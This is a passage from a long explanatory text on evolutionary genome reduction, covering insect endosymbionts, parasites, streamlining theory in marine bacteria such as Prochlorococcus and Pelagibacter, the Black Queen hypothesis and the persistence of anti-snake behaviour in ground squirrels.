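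How often it clicks depends on the size of the best group. Let U be the average number of new harmful mutations per individual per generation, and suppose that each reduces fitness by a proportion s. (Here s is the size of the harm, so it is positive.) In a very large population, mutation and selection balance when individuals carry U/s harmful mutations on average. The numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare independent events, so a share e^(−U/s) of the population carries none. As Metzger and Eule (2013), in *Muller's ratchet with overlapping generations*, explain, the best group in a population of N therefore has on average

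n₀ = N × e^(−U/s)

members. The rate of clicking depends on n₀ × s. When this product is small, the ratchet clicks often. When it is much larger than 1, clicks become exponentially rare. If each mutation reduces fitness by 2%, the formula gives:

| Population (N) | Harmful mutations per generation (U) | Size of best group (n₀) | n₀ × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 6,700 | 135 |
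| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 45 | 0.9 |

In the population of a thousand, chance can easily eliminate the seven fittest individuals. The population of a million is safe at the lower mutation rate, but doubling that rate shrinks its fittest group about 150-fold. Most bacteria have lower mutation rates than this example, but many harmful mutations also reduce fitness by much less than 2%, which makes U/s larger.

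Some symbionts have lived in insects for more than 200 million years, though they should have died out if nothing slowed the ratchet. *Mutational Meltdown in Primary Endosymbionts* (Allen, Light and colleagues, 2009) compared how fast one gene changes in symbioses of different ages. In *Riesia*, which has lived in the lice of people and other apes for 13 to 25 million years, the gene changes by 19% to 34% per 50 million years. In symbioses older than about 100 million years, it changes by only 1% to 2%. Allen and colleagues suggest that selection grows stronger as damage builds up, because insects with badly damaged bacteria leave fewer offspring.

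The comparison has two weaknesses. Allen and colleagues had no estimates of population size, which could also explain the difference. And if the same dates provide both the age and the rate, overestimating the age makes the rate look slower, because the rate is the amount of change divided by time. The louse symbionts provide some independent support. Those with more overall sequence change had a lower ratio of protein-altering to silent changes (dN/dS), as expected if purifying selection on the surviving genes had become stronger.

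### Useful genes disappear too

*Reductive Evolution in Bacteria* (2001) reports that *Buchnera* lacks *recA*, an important DNA repair gene, and has incomplete sets of other repair genes. It also lacks the genes for making phospholipids, the main material of cell membranes. Its aphid host can probably supply phospholipids or the enzymes to make them, but *Buchnera* copies its own DNA and would still benefit from repairing it.

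Two repair genes in the louse symbionts, *mutM* and *mutY*, protect against the same kind of DNA damage in different ways. Of the 34 lineages, 32 have lost one of these genes, but none has lost both. If the losses had been independent and evenly split between the genes, about seven lineages would have lost both. In *E. coli*, losing both raises the mutation rate far more than losing either one, so selection has probably eliminated lineages that lost the second gene.

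Boyd and colleagues found the same pattern in several pairs of genes with overlapping functions, including genes for respiration. Chance probably determined which gene was lost first, and the bacterium then had to keep the other. Boyd and colleagues suggest that losing such duplicates may be adaptive, but the pattern could also have arisen without such an advantage if drift removed the first gene and purifying selection then protected the second. Losing the first repair gene also raises the mutation rate somewhat, which speeds up the ratchet according to the formula above.

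### The smallest genomes known

Symbionts at different stages of shrinkage are alive today, sometimes within one group of bacteria. *Tokpelaia*, for instance, has a genome of about 2 million letters in some planthoppers, which are sap-sucking insects, and about a third of that in others. Mizutani, Moriyama and colleagues (2025), in *Complete genome of the mutualistic symbiont “Candidatus Nardonella sp.” Pin-AIST*, describe a much smaller genome that is specialised for making tyrosine, an amino acid that helps harden a weevil's outer skeleton. Smaller still are the genomes that Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, found when they examined 149 planthopper species:

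| Bacterium | Host | Genome (DNA letters) |
|---|---|---|
| *Tokpelaia*, largest | Planthoppers | about 2,000,000 |
| *Tokpelaia*, reduced | Planthoppers | 632,000–677,000 |
| *Buchnera* | Aphids | 412,000–671,000 |
| *Nardonella* | Black hard weevil | 226,287 |
| *Sulcia* | Planthoppers | 137,729–180,379 |
| *Vidania*, largest | Planthoppers | 136,554 |
| *Vidania*, smallest | Planthoppers | 50,141 |

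The smallest *Vidania* genome is less than half the size of the previous record and about a tenth the size of the engineered minimal cell's. The minimal cell can grow by itself in a rich medium, but *Vidania* cannot live outside its host.

This *Vidania* has 68 protein-coding genes with known functions. A second strain, in a distantly related planthopper, has 62 in a genome of 52,460 letters. The two genomes shrank independently after the strains split from an ancestor with about three times as much DNA, yet they kept almost the same genes. Most of these genes are for building proteins, and a few are for copying DNA. The ancestor could make seven amino acids, but both strains kept only the pathway for phenylalanine, which the insect turns into tyrosine for its outer skeleton. Michalik and colleagues think the two genomes may be as small as this kind of symbiosis allows.

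*Vidania* in a cave-dwelling planthopper can no longer make phenylalanine but still makes lysine, another component of the insect's covering. Michalik and colleagues suspect that a hard, dark covering is less necessary in a cave.

It is unclear how cells with so few genes work. *How do bacterial endosymbionts work with so few genes?* (McCutcheon, Garber and colleagues, 2024) reports that symbionts with genomes shorter than about 400,000 DNA letters almost always lose the ability to build their own outer envelope. Below about 200,000, they also begin to lose parts of the machinery for making proteins. The host probably supplies the membranes and many of the missing proteins, but researchers don't know how these proteins get in. *Cicada Endosymbionts Have tRNAs That Are Correctly Processed* gives indirect evidence that the host helps. The cicada symbionts lack some of the genes for finishing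 the small RNA molecules that carry amino acids, but they still contain the finished molecules.

### Partners and replacements

A host can survive the loss of a useful pathway if something else supplies the product. In one subfamily of aphids, an ancestral *Buchnera* lost the ability to make riboflavin, a B vitamin. *Unity Makes Strength* reports that this loss made a second bacterium, *Serratia symbiotica*, indispensable. The *Serratia* genome then began to shrink as well. It has 1.76 million letters in one aphid species of the subfamily and 0.65 million in another.

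A partner symbiont also makes further losses possible. *Complex host/symbiont integration of a multi-partner symbiotic system in the eusocial aphid* reports that the *Buchnera* genome is typically about 600,000 letters long, but only about 400,000 in several groups of aphids that depend on a second symbiont. Some of these groups acquired their second symbionts separately, and their *Buchnera* lost many of the same pathways.

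Changes in the host's diet or genes can have a similar effect. One *Buchnera* strain has lost the pathway for ornithine, which bacteria use to make the amino acid arginine. *Sequence Conservation and Functional Constraint on Intergenic Spacers in Reduced Genomes* notes that the strain's aphid host feeds on a plant whose sap is rich in arginine. But the aphid also has an enzyme with a related function, so diet may not explain the loss.

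In other cases a new arrival replaces the old symbiont. In several aphid species, other bacteria have replaced *Serratia*. In all the planthoppers missing both *Sulcia* and *Vidania*, Michalik and colleagues found fungi from a group that normally infects and kills insects. The lice seem to have replaced their bacteria so often that the two family trees rarely match.

Some hosts may be stuck with a failing symbiont. In periodical cicadas, the symbiont *Hodgkinia* has split into many lineages, each with only some of the original genes, so the insect has to maintain them all. Michalik and colleagues suggest that such a decline could eventually drive the host extinct. Biologists can sequence only the symbionts of surviving insects, so they don't know how often hosts have gone extinct this way.

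### Parasites that lost organs and pathways

An insect with a failing symbiont may leave fewer offspring, so selection on the host helps preserve what the symbiont does for it. Selection on the host doesn't preserve a parasite's abilities in this way, because the host gains nothing from them, but the parasite still needs whatever lets it infect hosts and reproduce.

*A cellular entity retaining only its replicative core* (Harada, Nishimura and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme example, *Sukunaarchaeum mirabile*, which the researchers found while sequencing DNA from a single-celled marine alga. It is an archaeon, one of a group of single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria, and its genome has only 238,000 letters, less than half the size of the smallest archaeal genome known before. More than half of that genome is for copying DNA and making proteins, according to Quanta Magazine's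 *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025). It has no recognisable genes for processing nutrients, whereas insect symbionts with genomes of similar size keep genes for making nutrients that their hosts need.

*Sukunaarchaeum* also has genes for unusually large proteins, which may help it interact with its host. The genes resemble no known genes, and there is a slim chance that some are metabolic genes that have changed beyond recognition. Nobody has yet seen the organism or identified its host, so researchers have only inferred from its DNA that it is a parasite.

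Some animals have lost whole organs. Tapeworms have no mouth or gut, although their relatives the flukes have both. Tapeworms live in the intestines of other animals and absorb digested food through their skin, which is densely covered in tiny projections that increase its surface area. Most of the body is a chain of segments, each with its own reproductive organs. One ripe segment of a beef tapeworm can contain up to about 100,000 eggs.

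*Sacculina* is a barnacle that parasitises crabs. The adult female has no limbs, gut or shell. Her body is a network of roots that absorbs food inside the crab and a sac of eggs under the crab's abdomen. Zoologists recognised *Sacculina* as a crustacean from its larvae, which still have limbs and swim. Because the larvae need limbs to swim, selection helps preserve the genes for building them, even though the adult no longer uses those genes.

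Selection probably favoured some of these losses. A gut takes a lot of energy to build and maintain, and a tapeworm surrounded by digested food could use that energy for eggs instead. But nobody has measured this advantage, and no living tapeworm has a half-reduced gut that would show how the loss proceeded. The advantage is easier to estimate for *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that lives in the water-carrying vessels of plants and has lost its flagella, the rotating filaments with which many bacteria swim. *The complete genome sequence of Xanthomonas albilineans* cites a growth disadvantage of about 2% for building and using flagella. If that figure holds for *Xylella*, selection could have removed unneeded flagella quickly, even in a fairly small population.

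Two other organisms have lost all or part of their mitochondria, the structures in which most complex cells use oxygen to release energy. *Monocercomonoides* is a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of animals, apparently without harming them. Anna Karnkowska and colleagues sequenced the genome of a strain from a chinchilla in 2016 and found no sign of a mitochondrion. It gets its energy without oxygen. Most complex cells also depend on mitochondria to assemble the clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins need, but *Monocercomonoides* does this with genes its ancestors acquired from bacteria. A free-living relative has the same bacterial genes and still has a reduced mitochondrion, so the replacement probably came before the loss. Once the mitochondrion had no function, either selection or drift could have removed it.

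*Henneguya salminicola*, a tiny relative of jellyfish that infects salmon muscle, still has structures that look like mitochondria. But in 2020 Dayana Yahalomi and colleagues found that it has no mitochondrial genome and has lost the ability to use oxygen for energy. It probably lives where there is little oxygen, which would have made that ability useless. We can't tell from the sequence alone whether losing the genes raised its fitness.

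### Small genomes and efficiency

Drift can remove genes that still raise fitness, so a small genome is not evidence that an organism is efficient. *The consequences of genetic drift for bacterial genome complexity* (2009) found that bacterial species with signs of stronger drift tend to have smaller genomes. If shrinkage usually resulted from selection for efficiency, the species under the most effective selection should have the smallest genomes instead. In animals and plants, where mutation tends to add DNA, strong drift is associated with larger genomes.

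Much of the shrinkage also saves little energy. The louse symbionts have similar numbers of working genes, and their genomes differ in size mostly because they retain different amounts of pseudogene DNA. By Lynch and Marinov's estimates, most of the energy is saved when a gene stops being expressed, so deleting its DNA afterward saves little more.

Some symbionts may use more energy than their ancestors did. *Buchnera* makes large amounts of GroEL, a protein that helps other proteins fold, possibly to compensate for accumulated damage. In planthoppers that lack *Sulcia* and whose *Vidania* have highly reduced genomes, the insect cells that house the bacteria contain unusually many mitochondria. This could mean that the host uses more energy to support the bacteria, although Michalik and colleagues did not measure energy use.

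Selection for economy can also shrink a genome. In *Strong Genome-Wide Selection Early in the Evolution of Prochlorococcus*, Sun and Blanchard (2014) studied an ocean bacterium that lives in vast populations. Like the insect symbionts, it has a reduced genome and has lost DNA repair genes. They attribute the genome's shrinkage to stronger selection.

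## Genomes of free-living marine bacteria, and dependence on neighbours

The oceans contain about 3 × 10²⁷ cells of *Prochlorococcus*, the bacterium with a reduced genome that Sun and Blanchard studied. Genetic drift, which did much to shrink *Buchnera*'s genome, should have little effect in such a large population. Many biologists have therefore concluded that having less DNA is an advantage in the sea.

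### The case for streamlining

Giovannoni, Thrash and Temperton (2014) argue in *Implications of streamlining theory for microbial ecology* that selection can favour small genomes where nutrients are scarce. Much of the open ocean is poor in nutrients such as nitrogen and phosphorus, and a cell with less DNA needs less of them to copy itself. It can also be smaller, which gives it more surface area relative to its volume for taking in nutrients. Each benefit is tiny, but selection can act on tiny differences if the effective population size (Ne) is large enough. The argument doesn't rely on faster copying, because bacteria with small genomes don't divide faster than others.

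A rough calculation gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose a tenth of a cell's scarcest nutrient goes into its DNA. By the conversion in the theory section, s is about 0.69 times the share of the budget saved. In a *Prochlorococcus* genome of 1.67 million letters, deleting 100 spare letters would then have a selection coefficient of

0.69 × 0.1 × 100 / 1,670,000 ≈ 0.000004

Selection could act on this saving if Ne were above about 250,000. The spread formula gives about 28 million generations for the deletion to take over a population of 10²⁵ cells, which is less than 80,000 years at one division a day.

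*Pelagibacter ubique*, whose group makes up about a quarter of all microbial cells in the oceans, is the best example of a bacterium with a streamlined genome. In *Genome Streamlining in a Cosmopolitan Oceanic Bacterium*, Giovannoni, Tripp and colleagues (2005) found that it has 1.31 million letters of DNA and 1,354 genes, the fewest genes then known in any free-living organism. Half of the gaps between its genes are at most three letters long, and it has no pseudogenes or recently duplicated genes.

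Unlike most insect symbionts, *Pelagibacter* can still make all 20 amino acids. But it has lost the pathways for five vitamins, nearly all the genes for movement, and most of the systems bacteria use to adjust to changing conditions. It divides about once every two days, and adding nutrients doesn't speed it up. Other marine bacteria, with genomes of 4.0 to 5.3 million letters, can grow quickly when food suddenly arrives. In 2005 the researchers could grow *Pelagibacter* in seawater but not in an artificial medium, and they couldn't tell why from its genome.

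*Prochlorococcus* has also lost versatility. *Accelerated evolution associated with genome reduction in a free-living prokaryote* (2005) describes it as restricted to latitudes below 40 degrees, with different strains largely confined to different depths. According to the study, small cells and genomes are an advantage both near the surface, where nutrients are scarce, and deeper down, where light is scarce. Sun and Blanchard concluded that most of the genome shrinkage happened soon after *Prochlorococcus* split from its relative *Synechococcus*, through the loss of many genes that each had a small effect on fitness.

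Some successful marine bacteria have large genomes. Giovannoni, Thrash and Temperton argue that each way of life requires a minimum of complexity, and that selection can remove only what exceeds it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a large genome can always be attributed to a demanding way of life.

### Estimating the effective population

Streamlining theory depends on the effective population size (Ne) being large. The review *Decoding populations in the ocean microbiome* distinguishes Ne from the census size, the actual number of cells. Researchers can estimate the census size by counting cells in seawater samples, but they have to infer Ne from DNA.

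They usually start with silent DNA changes, which they assume to be neutral. Mutation adds such differences to a population, and drift removes them more slowly when Ne is large. In an organism with one copy of each gene, the two processes balance when

π = 2 × Ne × μ

Here π is the chance that two randomly chosen cells differ at a given silent site, and μ is the mutation rate per DNA letter per division. Sequencing wild cells gives π. Measuring μ requires a mutation accumulation experiment like those with *Bacillus*, which is hard to do with *Prochlorococcus* because the cells grow poorly on solid media.

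Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Prochlorococcus have low global mutation rate and small effective population size*, managed to do it. They started 150 lines from a single cell and restarted each line from one colony 39 times over 1,065 days. In the 141 surviving lines they found 170 single-letter changes, but 79 of these were in one gene and improved survival, so selection had favoured them. The researchers therefore based their estimate on the 41 lines without mutations in that gene. Those lines had 30 changes after 1,258 divisions each, in a genome of about 1,656,000 letters:

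μ = 30 / (41 × 1,258 × 1,656,000) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This mutation rate is similar to that of marine bacteria with much larger genomes, even though *Prochlorococcus* has lost several repair genes. In one of its populations, two cells differ at about 1.3% of silent sites, so the effective population size (Ne) is about 0.013 / (2 × 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰), or 19 million. The average for four populations was 17 million.

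An earlier study had estimated an effective population size (Ne) of about a billion and argued that the true figure was closer to 10 trillion. It had pooled cells from an entire branch of *Prochlorococcus*. Chen and colleagues found that this branch consists of many populations that rarely exchange DNA. Cells from separate populations differ more than cells from the same one, so pooling them inflates the measured genetic diversity (π) and therefore the estimate of Ne.

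Chen and colleagues think repeated selective sweeps are the main reason so many cells have so small an Ne. These bacteria exchange so little DNA that a beneficial mutation carries its whole genome with it as it spreads, eliminating most of the population's other variation. Diversity then takes a very long time to recover. A population crash has a similar effect.

An Ne of 17 million is in the middle of the known range for bacteria and their relatives. It is well below the 110 to 220 million estimated for several marine bacteria with larger genomes, although streamlining theory predicts that bacteria with smaller genomes have larger effective populations. But 17 million is far above the 250,000 needed for selection to remove 100 spare letters in the calculation above, so the estimate doesn't rule out selection for a small genome today.

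### A bottleneck when the genome shrank

*Prochlorococcus* lost most of its DNA long ago, so we may learn little about the cause from today's Ne. Zhang, Hellweger and Luo (2024), in *Genome reduction occurred in early Prochlorococcus*, tried to estimate Ne at the time. They date the main loss to the "Snowball Earth" glaciations, between about 720 and 635 million years ago. *Prochlorococcus* rarely grows below about 10°C, so they think it survived only in a few refuges, such as channels of salty water within sea ice.

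The evidence comes from mutations that replace one amino acid with another. Radical changes, in which the new amino acid has very different chemical properties, usually do more harm than conservative changes, in which the properties are similar. Strong drift lets more harmful changes become fixed in the population, which raises the ratio of radical to conservative changes. This ratio is higher in the strains descended from the ancestor whose genome shrank than in a branch that split off earlier and kept a larger genome.

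To find out how small a population has to be to produce this pattern, the team simulated bacteria that grow, mutate and exchange DNA. The ratio rose only when Ne was about 10,000 to 100,000 or lower, which is in the range of some bacteria that live inside hosts. The table applies the earlier assumption about nutrients to these figures. Each entry is Ne × s for deleting spare DNA, and selection has little effect when it is well below 1:

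| Spare DNA deleted | Ne of 10,000 | Ne of 100,000 | Ne of 17 million | Ne of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 letter | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.7 | 41 |
| 100 letters | 0.04 | 0.4 | 70 | 4,100 |
| 1,000 letters | 0.4 | 4 | 700 | 41,000 |

At an Ne of 10,000, even the DNA of a whole spare gene would reduce fitness too little for selection to remove it efficiently. Selection could still have silenced unneeded genes, which saves far more than deleting their DNA. But saving DNA could not have been the main reason for the shrinkage if the population was this small.

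The simulation results depend on assumptions about how much harm each kind of change does, although the threshold was similar for three other bacterial species. Sun and Blanchard concluded instead that Ne was large during the same early period, because they found signs of strong purifying selection across the genome. Such signs depend on the importance of the surviving genes as well as on population size, so they don't establish that Ne was large. The low estimate has somewhat better support, but both estimates use DNA from living strains to infer the size of a population that lived more than 600 million years ago.

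Zhang and colleagues accept that a small genome may be an advantage now, whatever made it small, and that purifying selection may keep it small. They also accept that selection may have done more to shrink genomes in *Pelagibacter*'s group. Those bacteria exchange DNA often, which helps selection act on each mutation separately. Exchange accounts for about 60 times as much of their variation as mutation does, compared with one to three times in *Prochlorococcus*.

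### Smaller genomes in smaller populations

A fairer test of streamlining theory would compare related bacteria that share a habitat but have genomes of different sizes. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A neutral process of genome reduction in marine bacterioplankton*, a preprint on bioRxiv, did this for the Roseobacter group, which makes up as much as a fifth of the bacteria in coastal waters. They sequenced 437 lines from mutation accumulation experiments and combined the results with earlier data on *Ruegeria*:

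| Bacterium | Genome (million letters) | Mutations per 10 billion letters copied | Ne (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHUG, a free-living group | 2.6 | 7.1–7.9 | 18 |
| *Sulfitobacter pontiacus* | 3.5 | 3.6 | 40 |
| *Dinoroseobacter shibae* | 4.4 | 1.8 | 74 |
| *Ruegeria pomeroyi* | 4.6 | 1.4 | 151 |

Bacteria with smaller genomes tend to have smaller effective populations, which is the reverse of what streamlining theory predicts. Wang and colleagues propose that drift weakens selection for accurate DNA copying, so the mutation rate rises and purifying selection can no longer protect the less important genes.

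With only four species, chance would put them in this order once in 24 times. The estimate for *Dinoroseobacter* also relies on just two distinct genomes. The higher mutation rate may not be enough to explain the smaller genomes. A model that Wang and colleagues cite predicts that a tenfold rise in the mutation rate will shrink a genome by 30%, but CHUG's rate is only five or six times *Ruegeria*'s and its genome is 43% smaller. Part of the difference could come from the kinds of mutation. *Spontaneous mutations of a model heterotrophic marine bacterium* found that *Ruegeria* has a bias towards deletions, which could account for much of the variation in genome size within the group.

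The habitats also differ more than they should for this comparison. Several of these species live with algae, where nutrients are more plentiful than in open water. Wang and colleagues therefore say that their result counts against streamlining theory but is not enough to reject it. The theory should work best in the nutrient-poor centres of the oceans, and nobody has yet made the same comparison among the bacteria that dominate there.

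### Replies from defenders of the theory

Giovannoni, Thrash and Temperton had already called the low estimates of Ne a "stumbling block". Filatov and Kirkpatrick (2024), in *How does evolution work in superabundant microbes?*, question the estimates themselves. They point out that an Ne of one to ten million is no more than the number of cells in half a litre of seawater. Even a severe population crash is unlikely to have left so few cells of a species that lives across the world's oceans.

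Their explanation is that silent changes may not be neutral in such enormous populations. If Ne were really 10 trillion, selection could act on a fitness difference of one part in 10 trillion, and hardly any mutation would have a smaller effect than that. Selection would then remove most silent changes, and the resulting low diversity would make the formula underestimate the population size.

The required cost is tiny. If every silent change reduced fitness by the same amount s, harmful variants would settle at a frequency of about μ / s, and two random cells would differ at about 2μ / s of silent sites. For *Prochlorococcus*, a diversity of 1.3% requires

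s ≈ 2 × 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 0.013 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸

A cost of one part in 20 million would therefore produce the observed diversity in a population of any larger size.

This shows only that the low estimates could be wrong. Nobody has measured such small reductions in fitness, and real silent changes must vary in their effects. Repeated sweeps also explain the low diversity without assuming that every silent change affects fitness. Filatov and Kirkpatrick suggest using pseudogenes as a neutral reference if mutations in them don't affect fitness, but streamlined genomes contain few pseudogenes.

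Luiselli, Rouzaud-Cornabas and colleagues (2024), in *Genome Streamlining*, simulated two million generations of evolution in organisms with genomes of about 14,000 letters. When they made the population 16 times larger, the organisms lost much of the DNA between their genes but kept the genes, so the share of DNA in genes rose from 69% to 88%. A 16-fold increase in the mutation rate also raised that share, but the organisms lost genes as well.

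Spare DNA used no nutrients in these simulations, but it was a disadvantage because it gave large deletions and rearrangements more places to start, and these could damage nearby genes. Selection could therefore favour a compact genome even where nutrients are plentiful. *Pelagibacter*, with its tiny gaps between genes and lack of pseudogenes, resembles the organisms from the larger simulated populations. This is some evidence for a large Ne, but it doesn't measure it. When Wang and colleagues posted their study, nobody had done a mutation accumulation experiment with *Pelagibacter*.

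### The Black Queen hypothesis

Saving resources does not explain how a cell can survive without a function it needs. *Prochlorococcus* lives in sunlit water, where light acting on dissolved organic matter produces hydrogen peroxide. Sterile seawater can accumulate enough peroxide in a few hours of sunlight to kill a pure culture of *Prochlorococcus*. Yet no *Prochlorococcus* genome sequenced by 2012 had *katG*, the gene for catalase-peroxidase, an enzyme that breaks down peroxide. Most *Synechococcus* genomes have the gene.

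Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012), in *The Black Queen Hypothesis*, explain the loss by the protection that other bacteria provide. Peroxide passes through cell membranes about as easily as water does, so when a cell destroys the peroxide inside it, more diffuses in from outside. This makes the surrounding water safer for its neighbours. Morris and colleagues call such a function "leaky", because other cells share its benefit. They call the cells that perform it *helpers* and those that have lost it *beneficiaries*.

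The hypothesis is named after the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, which players usually try to avoid but someone must end up with. Similarly, each cell does better without a function that uses resources and leaks benefits to its neighbours, but the community needs some cells to keep it. This is the closest bacterial parallel to the outsourcing that Bostrom imagines.

Whether selection favours the loss depends on two quantities. The benefit, B, is the share of a scarce resource that the mutant saves. If the ancestor needs an amount Q_A per cell and the mutant needs Q_M, then

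B = (Q_A − Q_M) / Q_A

The catalase enzyme contains iron, which is scarce in parts of the ocean. Morris and colleagues estimate that a *Prochlorococcus* cell without it needs about 0.2% less iron, so B is 0.002. If growth rises in proportion and cells divide once a day, the ratio of mutants to ancestors grows by about 0.0014 a day. Starting from one cell in 10²⁵, the mutants would reach 99% of the population in

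ln(99 × 10²⁵) / 0.0014 ≈ 45,000 days

or a little over 120 years. This assumes that the first mutant escapes chance extinction, that iron always limits growth and that the whole ocean is perfectly mixed. Real spread would take longer, but the saving is large enough for selection to favour it even at an Ne of 10,000, where Ne × s would be about 14. The loss of catalase therefore doesn't depend on which side is right about Ne. It also seems to have happened before the main shrinkage, because the strains with larger genomes lack the gene too.

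The other quantity is the cost, C, of depending on neighbours. Let k be the rate at which a cell and its neighbours together remove peroxide around it, and k_M the rate it needs for full growth. For a mutant that cannot survive alone, a simple version of the model gives

C = (k_M − k) / k_M

as long as k is below k_M. If k is higher, there is no cost. A mutant spreads only if B exceeds C. With a benefit of 0.2%, the neighbours must therefore provide at least 99.8% of the protection the mutant needs.

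### Why some cells have to keep the function

Suppose that when every cell in a population makes catalase, the population removes peroxide ten times as fast as necessary, and that this rate is proportional to the number of producers. The first mutants that don't make catalase save iron and are still fully protected. Mutants keep spreading until producers make up about a tenth of the population. Below 9.98%, the harm from too little protection exceeds the 0.2% benefit of saving iron, and producers grow faster than mutants. Selection keeps both types because each does better when it is less common.

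This limit disappears if unrelated species provide enough protection. Mutants can then replace every producer in their own species without making the water more dangerous. This may have happened in *Prochlorococcus*. Bacteria often pass *katG* between species, yet *Prochlorococcus* has not regained it, which Morris and colleagues take as a sign that the gene would bring no net benefit.

They suggest that the same process explains why other useful functions are rare. Turning nitrogen gas into a usable form takes a lot of energy, and some of the product escapes to other cells. The species that do this make up less than 1% of ocean cyanobacteria, the group that includes *Prochlorococcus*. Some bacteria release molecules that keep iron dissolved, and others use that iron without making the molecules themselves. These patterns fit the hypothesis, but a function can also be rare because most species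 never had it.

### Testing protection from peroxide

Calfee, Bowden and Zinser (2025), in *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress*, tested how well different neighbours protect *Prochlorococcus*. Alone, it grew normally at peroxide levels below 100 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre), which are typical of the open ocean. At 350 nanomolar, which rain can produce, about 99% of the cells died.

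Peroxide did not harm *Prochlorococcus* grown with the bacterium *Alteromonas*, because *Alteromonas* removed the peroxide within a day. *Synechococcus*, at its natural density, reduced deaths about tenfold. In another test, the researchers added 800 nanomolar peroxide in steps over one day to imitate production by sunlight. More than 99.9% of *Prochlorococcus* cells died when grown alone, about 90% died with *Synechococcus*, and none died with *Alteromonas*. In a similar test, two species of tiny algae gave about as much protection as *Synechococcus*. Heat-killed cells gave none, so the protection requires living neighbours.

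*Synechococcus* and the algae compete with *Prochlorococcus* for light and nutrients. They use resources to make protective enzymes that also help *Prochlorococcus*, their most abundant rival. They can't easily stop making them, because they need the enzymes themselves.

The researchers also multiplied each helper's peroxide removal rate by its typical abundance in the ocean. If all other bacteria removed peroxide as fast as *Alteromonas*, they would account for about 90% of the total removal. But many don't, since *Pelagibacter* also lacks catalase. If only a tenth of them removed it that fast, their share would fall to about 46%, and *Synechococcus* and the algae would remove the rest.

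### Bacteria that cannot make an amino acid

Amino acids allow a more direct test, because researchers can delete a gene and measure how the mutant grows. Ramesh, Fara and colleagues (2026), in *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, made three mutant strains of *E. coli*, one unable to make methionine, one proline and one tryptophan. They mixed the mutants with normal cells, at about one mutant in every ten cells, in chambers less than a thousandth of a millimetre high, and followed individual cells under a microscope.

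| Conditions | Normal cells (growth rate per hour) | Mutants (growth rate per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing amino acid supplied | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| No amino acids supplied | 0.70 | 0.23 |

When the researchers supplied the missing amino acid, the mutants grew about 7% faster than normal cells. With that advantage, a mutant that started as one cell in a million would make up half the population after about 230 hours, or ten days. The gain was statistically clear for tryptophan but only borderline for the other two amino acids.

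The advantage was about the same for all three amino acids, although they take different amounts of energy to make. Normal cells make less of an amino acid when it is available outside the cell, but they don't shut the pathway down completely. Ramesh and colleagues think the mutants benefit by saving the energy that this remaining activity uses, which may be similar for the three pathways. In earlier evolution experiments, such mutants could also outcompete normal cells when the surroundings contained enough of the amino acid.

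Without that supply, the mutants had to live on what their neighbours leaked, and they grew only a third as fast as normal cells. They did even worse in clusters, where they competed for the little that was leaked. A 10% increase in the share of mutants nearby reduced their growth by 7% to 12%. Normal cells also grew slightly more slowly next to mutants. According to the team's model, cells would have to leak about 25 times as much before the mutants could outgrow them.

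How easily a substance leaks out of cells may help determine which functions bacteria can safely lose. Peroxide passes freely through membranes, but most amino acids leave a cell only through transport proteins. *Pelagibacter* fits this pattern because it has lost catalase, which breaks down peroxide, but still makes every amino acid. Its inability to make some vitamins fits too, because a cell needs them only in small amounts.

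The experiment used one species that was growing steadily in a crowded space. Open water is better mixed, and dying cells there can add far more amino acids than living ones leak. Viruses kill an estimated 20% to 40% of marine bacteria every day, releasing their contents. A pathway for making an amino acid could therefore become useless in the sea even if neighbours leaked very little.

### How secure the dependence is

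This kind of dependence doesn't require cooperation. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* describes the helpers as passive, because they need not gain anything from the cells they help. The dependence is still fairly secure when helpers need the function themselves, as *Alteromonas* needs protection from peroxide. But because the helpers need not benefit from helping, selection on them need not preserve a level of protection that suits the beneficiaries.

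Frequency dependence can prevent a function from disappearing, but only if producers recover before the beneficiaries die out. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* notes that even when losing a gene is adaptive, the resulting types may not be able to coexist. In the peroxide experiments, twelve hours at 600 nanomolar killed 99% of *Prochlorococcus* cells, even though the researchers then removed all the peroxide. At 400 nanomolar, about 40% died after twelve hours and 94% after two days. Helpers that take several days to clear peroxide from the water may therefore act too late to save most of the population.

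Yet a few cells usually survived. After the exposure to 350 nanomolar hydrogen peroxide, the 1% of *Prochlorococcus* that remained were growing again by the sixth day, although the peroxide was still there. *Prochlorococcus* has remained the most abundant photosynthetic organism in the ocean without its own catalase, so its neighbours must usually protect it well enough.

Losing a shared function may make it easier to evolve a new one. *The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis* describes a model in which some lineages stop producing a shared substance while others continue. Under some conditions, new gene functions evolved more readily in this model than through gene duplication alone, even when carrying extra genes reduced fitness. The effect disappeared when making the shared substance reduced fitness very little.

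## Why some useless traits persist

*Prochlorococcus* could have lost its catalase gene in little more than a century, by the calculation in the last section. Ground squirrels in California's Lake Tahoe basin have lived without predatory snakes for an estimated 70,000 years, yet they still treat snakes as dangerous.

Lahti and colleagues give several reasons why a trait might outlast its original use. It may have another use, or share genes with a useful trait. Keeping it may reduce fitness too little for selection to remove it, especially if the animal expresses it only when something triggers it. A mutation that would eliminate the trait may not have arisen, or migrants may keep bringing the trait back from places where it is still useful.

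### Ground squirrels and snakes

The blood of California ground squirrels binds and weakens rattlesnake venom. The squirrels also confront snakes, waving their tails and throwing sand. Coss and Biardi (1997), in *Individual variation in the antisnake behavior of California ground squirrels (Spermophilus beecheyi)*, tested 80 wild-caught adults from ten sites. Rattlesnakes and gopher snakes (which have no venom but also eat squirrels) were abundant at five of the sites and rare or absent at the other five. Each squirrel met a caged rattlesnake and a caged gopher snake, five days apart. Every squirrel recognised both as dangerous, stretching out its body and bristling its tail.

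The squirrels from sites with few or no snakes had lost part of the defence. They were more agitated, spent more time within striking range of the gopher snake, and combined their defensive actions in a less organised way.

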